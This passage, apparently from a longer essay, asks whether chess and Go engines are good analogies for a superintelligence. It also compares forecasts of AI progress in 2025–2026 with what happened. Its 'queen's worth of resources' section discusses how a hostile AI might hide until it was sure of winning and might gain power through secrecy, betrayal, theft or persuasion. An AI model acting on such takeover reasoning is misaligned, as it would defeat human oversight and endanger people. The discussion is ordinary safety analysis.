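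He expects the same of more general systems, because they are subject to the same physics as people. A superintelligence asked to increase paperclip production would probably recommend good equipment, cheap metals and factories near their raw materials. If it had to design a fusion power plant, it would start from known approaches, run imperfect simulations and plan experiments. It would do all this better than people, but people would recognise what it was doing.

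Ted counts a move as comprehensible if an expert can explain why it is one of the top candidates, even if the expert can't say why it is better than the alternatives. This is a low bar. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas could presumably have explained most of its moves this well, but they chose the same move in only a quarter of the first puzzles. Some chess play doesn't meet even this standard. In the longest six-piece endings, Kasparov's analysts couldn't tell which of two positions came first. AlphaZero may have been comprehensible partly because it was well short of perfect, and because most of its games were decided with many pieces on the board.

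AlphaZero's losses to Stockfish show that it wasn't perfect, but Stockfish is also superhuman, so those losses are weak evidence of what people could do against AlphaZero. KataGo's losses to Pelrine are better evidence that people can beat a superhuman engine. One commenter mentions such wins and also points out that Go engines changed opening play, and that people now play early corner invasions they used to consider bad.

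Yudkowsky objected in the comments that a stronger mind has a larger advantage in complicated and poorly understood domains than in chess. His examples were tic-tac-toe, where no superintelligence can beat a short program, and a war in which present-day Russia could easily conquer the Earth of the 11th century. He placed chess between the two, but much closer to tic-tac-toe. Another commenter replied that returns to intelligence might diminish faster in a complicated world. This commenter argued that Russia would win with its tanks and factories, and that 200 people with modern knowledge but no equipment might not accomplish much.

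The games fit Yudkowsky's ordering to some extent. Tic-tac-toe leaves no gap between people and machines, Tinsley was probably close to perfect at checkers, and chess and Go engines are far ahead of any person. But these are only four games, and frequent draws make the gaps in checkers and chess look smaller. The two sides may also mean different things by a complicated domain. It could be one with more good moves to discover, which should help the stronger player, or one with more chance, which should help the weaker one.

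Ted's appeal to physics also has a problem, because knowing a set of rules doesn't reveal everything they allow. People can know the rules of chess without knowing about the 517-move wins, and physicists are in a similar position with the laws of nature. A commenter argued that AlphaZero found no shortcuts because chess has none, whereas living cells prove that physics permits machinery far beyond what people can build. Physical limits rule out some inventions, but the ones that remain possible may still look unfamiliar.

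### A queen's worth of resources

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity fighting a superintelligence to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and said there was no point in working out the details because you can't expect to win. titotal, who had beaten Stockfish with an extra queen, answered that an amateur can win with enough extra material. If people discovered a hostile AI early, it would still depend on them for electricity and computers, and the world's armies would be on their side. A weaker AI under human control might therefore defeat a cleverer hostile one.

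The weakest form of this argument, that no amount of intelligence can find a winning plan where none exists, is certainly true. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* gives the example of a chess superintelligence with only its king and pawns, which even an unpractised player could defeat.

The size of the advantage people would need is less clear, because it differed greatly between chess engines. Leela, which had practised playing without its queen, was far stronger at that handicap than Stockfish. Someone who had seen only titotal's games would have been far too confident about what a queen is worth. titotal doesn't claim to know what advantage in a real conflict would be equivalent to a queen, but expects it would have to be much more than 30% more people.

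titotal also concedes that secret information, new technology and betrayal would all favour the more intelligent side. Readers added that a hostile AI would hide until it was sure of winning, so people might never get the early fight that the argument assumes. One pointed out that knowledge is a resource too, and that an AI trained on most of the world's writing would start with plenty of it. Another mentioned strategy games in which the computer player cheats by taking extra resources, and people still beat it.

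These replies identify the weakest part of the analogy. In handicap chess, both players can see that the engine has no queen. The engine can't pretend to be weak before the game, and it can capture its opponent's pieces but can't use them. In a real conflict, one side might acquire the other's resources by theft or persuasion. titotal's games show that winning against a much cleverer opponent isn't impossible in principle, which was the claim Miles had made, but they can't show how likely it is.

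### Rules, winners and ceilings

Some critics reject any inference from games. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* argues that chess misled people because it has simple rules and hides no information. A program can foresee the consequences of a chess move, whereas Thomas Edison had to try 1,600 materials to find a good light bulb filament. The article also argues that knowledge matters more than computing power in most work, and that a physics student who has reached the limits of current knowledge after 20 textbooks gains little from another 180. It therefore predicts that AI will level off near human level in many tasks.

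A reader answered that chess programs can't calculate everything either, and depend on rules of thumb that they or their programmers learned by trial and error. Results in mathematics have since shown that AI can go beyond what people already know. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. But mathematics also has fixed rules, and a computer can check a proof much as it can check who won a game. Mathematics is therefore one of the fields where an inference from games should work best, and AI's success there is limited evidence of how well it could run a company or test a drug.

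Outside games, it may also be unclear who is ahead. *Superhuman isn't well specified* contrasts chess, where unassisted people will never catch up with engines, with a program for detecting pneumonia. Radiologists sometimes disagree about an image, so the program's score depends on whose reading counts as correct. On The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly objects more broadly that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, because there are many kinds of thinking and no single measure. Elo avoids this difficulty in chess because every kind of skill counts towards the same result, but most of life has no such result.

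The size of the gap between engines and people also depends on how good people are at the game. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* (Am I Stronger Yet?) asks whether Stockfish would easily beat Carlsen because computers are so good at chess or because even Carlsen is bad at it. If evolution left people poorly equipped for chess, engines may be further ahead at chess than AI will be at tasks that suit human brains better. Most of the famous game programs were also tuned for one game, as NYU's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* points out, so they are poor models of a general system.

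*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, turns the objection about ceilings into a testable prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor think people lose to chess engines mainly because people are slow, and that speed seldom matters as much elsewhere. They argue that in some fields chance limits performance, and trained people are already close to that limit. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

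*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, objects that speed wasn't the obstacle to predicting protein shapes, where people had stalled at about 40% accuracy and AI reached about 90%. It also cites the Forecasting Research Institute's projection that AI would match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. In July 2026, the institute announced that AI had probably already done so, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, a forecaster, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete.

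*Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that an AI then won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best programs. The programs' score against the professionals was −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.3 in spring 2026 and −0.3 in the summer; a score of zero would mean the two groups did equally well. The summer difference is far too small to be statistically significant, and four of the professionals finished above every individual program.

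Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore held so far, but only just. AI should catch up with the best human forecasters whether chance then stops it at roughly their level or it continues to improve, so the results in 2026 would look much the same either way. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, adds that the tests mostly use traditional questions, such as who will win an election, and that it isn't yet clear how well AI can forecast what would follow from each outcome.

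### Which predictions people remember

Even within games, the record of what people expected is not a fair sample, because people repeat champions' wrong predictions as good stories. David Levy won his ten-year bet against chess programs, but in 1996, according to *AI is not normal technology*, he said Kasparov would beat Deep Blue six games to none and that he would stake his life on it. Kasparov won 4–2. Writers can make Levy look farsighted or overconfident by choosing which prediction to quote.

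Some of the mistaken predictions were cautious rather than boastful, however. In *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, Regan admits that he had expected humans to stay ahead of computers at Go until at least 2030. He had extrapolated from other games and hedged his estimate, but it was still at least thirteen years too late.

Whether people seem to overestimate or underestimate AI can depend on which predictions are chosen. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), an anonymous website, collects the "loudest" public claims about AI. By August 2026 it had settled five, and only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The other four overestimated progress, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Someone who read only this site would conclude that people overestimate AI, while someone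 who read only old quotations about chess and Go would conclude the opposite.

Most of the old predictions also came without probabilities. Before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, Hajin Lee and two forecasting sites gave odds, but most players just named a winner. A person who gives an event a 10% chance isn't wrong if it happens once. If ten such events all happen, the person was almost certainly too confident that they wouldn't, but checking this requires ten numerical forecasts, and no professional in the Go or chess cases left such a series.

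### A scored record outside games

Benjamin Todd's article compares numerical forecasts of AI progress from several groups with what happened over about 18 months. Todd found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

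| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
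| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Not yet (most forecasters) | Not yet |

Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were well above average but still much too low. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a famous mathematical problem by the end of 2027. He blames two mistakes. Although progress had sped up in 2024, he often guessed halfway between the old and new trends. He also hadn't appreciated that, on the curve AI was following, going from 10% to 20% on a test is as easy as going from 2% to 4%.

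One of the most accurate forecasts was *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers considered extreme. Overall, events have moved 70–90% as fast as it described, but it underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would have a revenue rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

Todd's comparison avoids some of the problems with old quotations because many of the forecasters gave numerical answers to the same questions before the outcomes were known. Todd and AI Forecast Ledger disagree partly because a claim that comes true a year late is a miss on a list of hits and misses, while Todd would call it fairly accurate.

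The rows of the table aren't independent, however. If AI in general improved faster than expected after 2024, nearly every forecast about it would turn out too low for the same reason. The record is therefore closer to one large surprise than to several, and a slowdown could make forecasts too high just as consistently. The company leaders' good result is also hard to interpret. Like Deep Blue's designers and DeepMind before them, they knew what their laboratories were working on, but they also had a commercial interest in optimism, and optimism happened to suit a period of fast progress.

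Lee Sedol's forecast is the closest parallel among the games. He judged the October 2015 version of AlphaGo quite well but didn't anticipate how much it would improve by March 2016. Todd's forecasters made the same kind of error, about speed. Nobody had asked them how good AI could eventually become. Scores on FrontierMath can't exceed 100%, and people already know the answers to its problems, so even a perfect score wouldn't show how much harder a problem AI could solve. Revenue depends on customers as well as on AI's ability. The open problems go beyond what people had achieved, but the researchers were asked only when AI would solve one.

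Todd's record is good evidence that most people recently underestimated how fast AI would reach and pass human level in some tasks. It is almost no evidence about whether they underestimate what lies far above that level. Nobody can check a belief about the best possible doctor or diplomat the way a computer could check John Roycroft's belief about two bishops against a knight.
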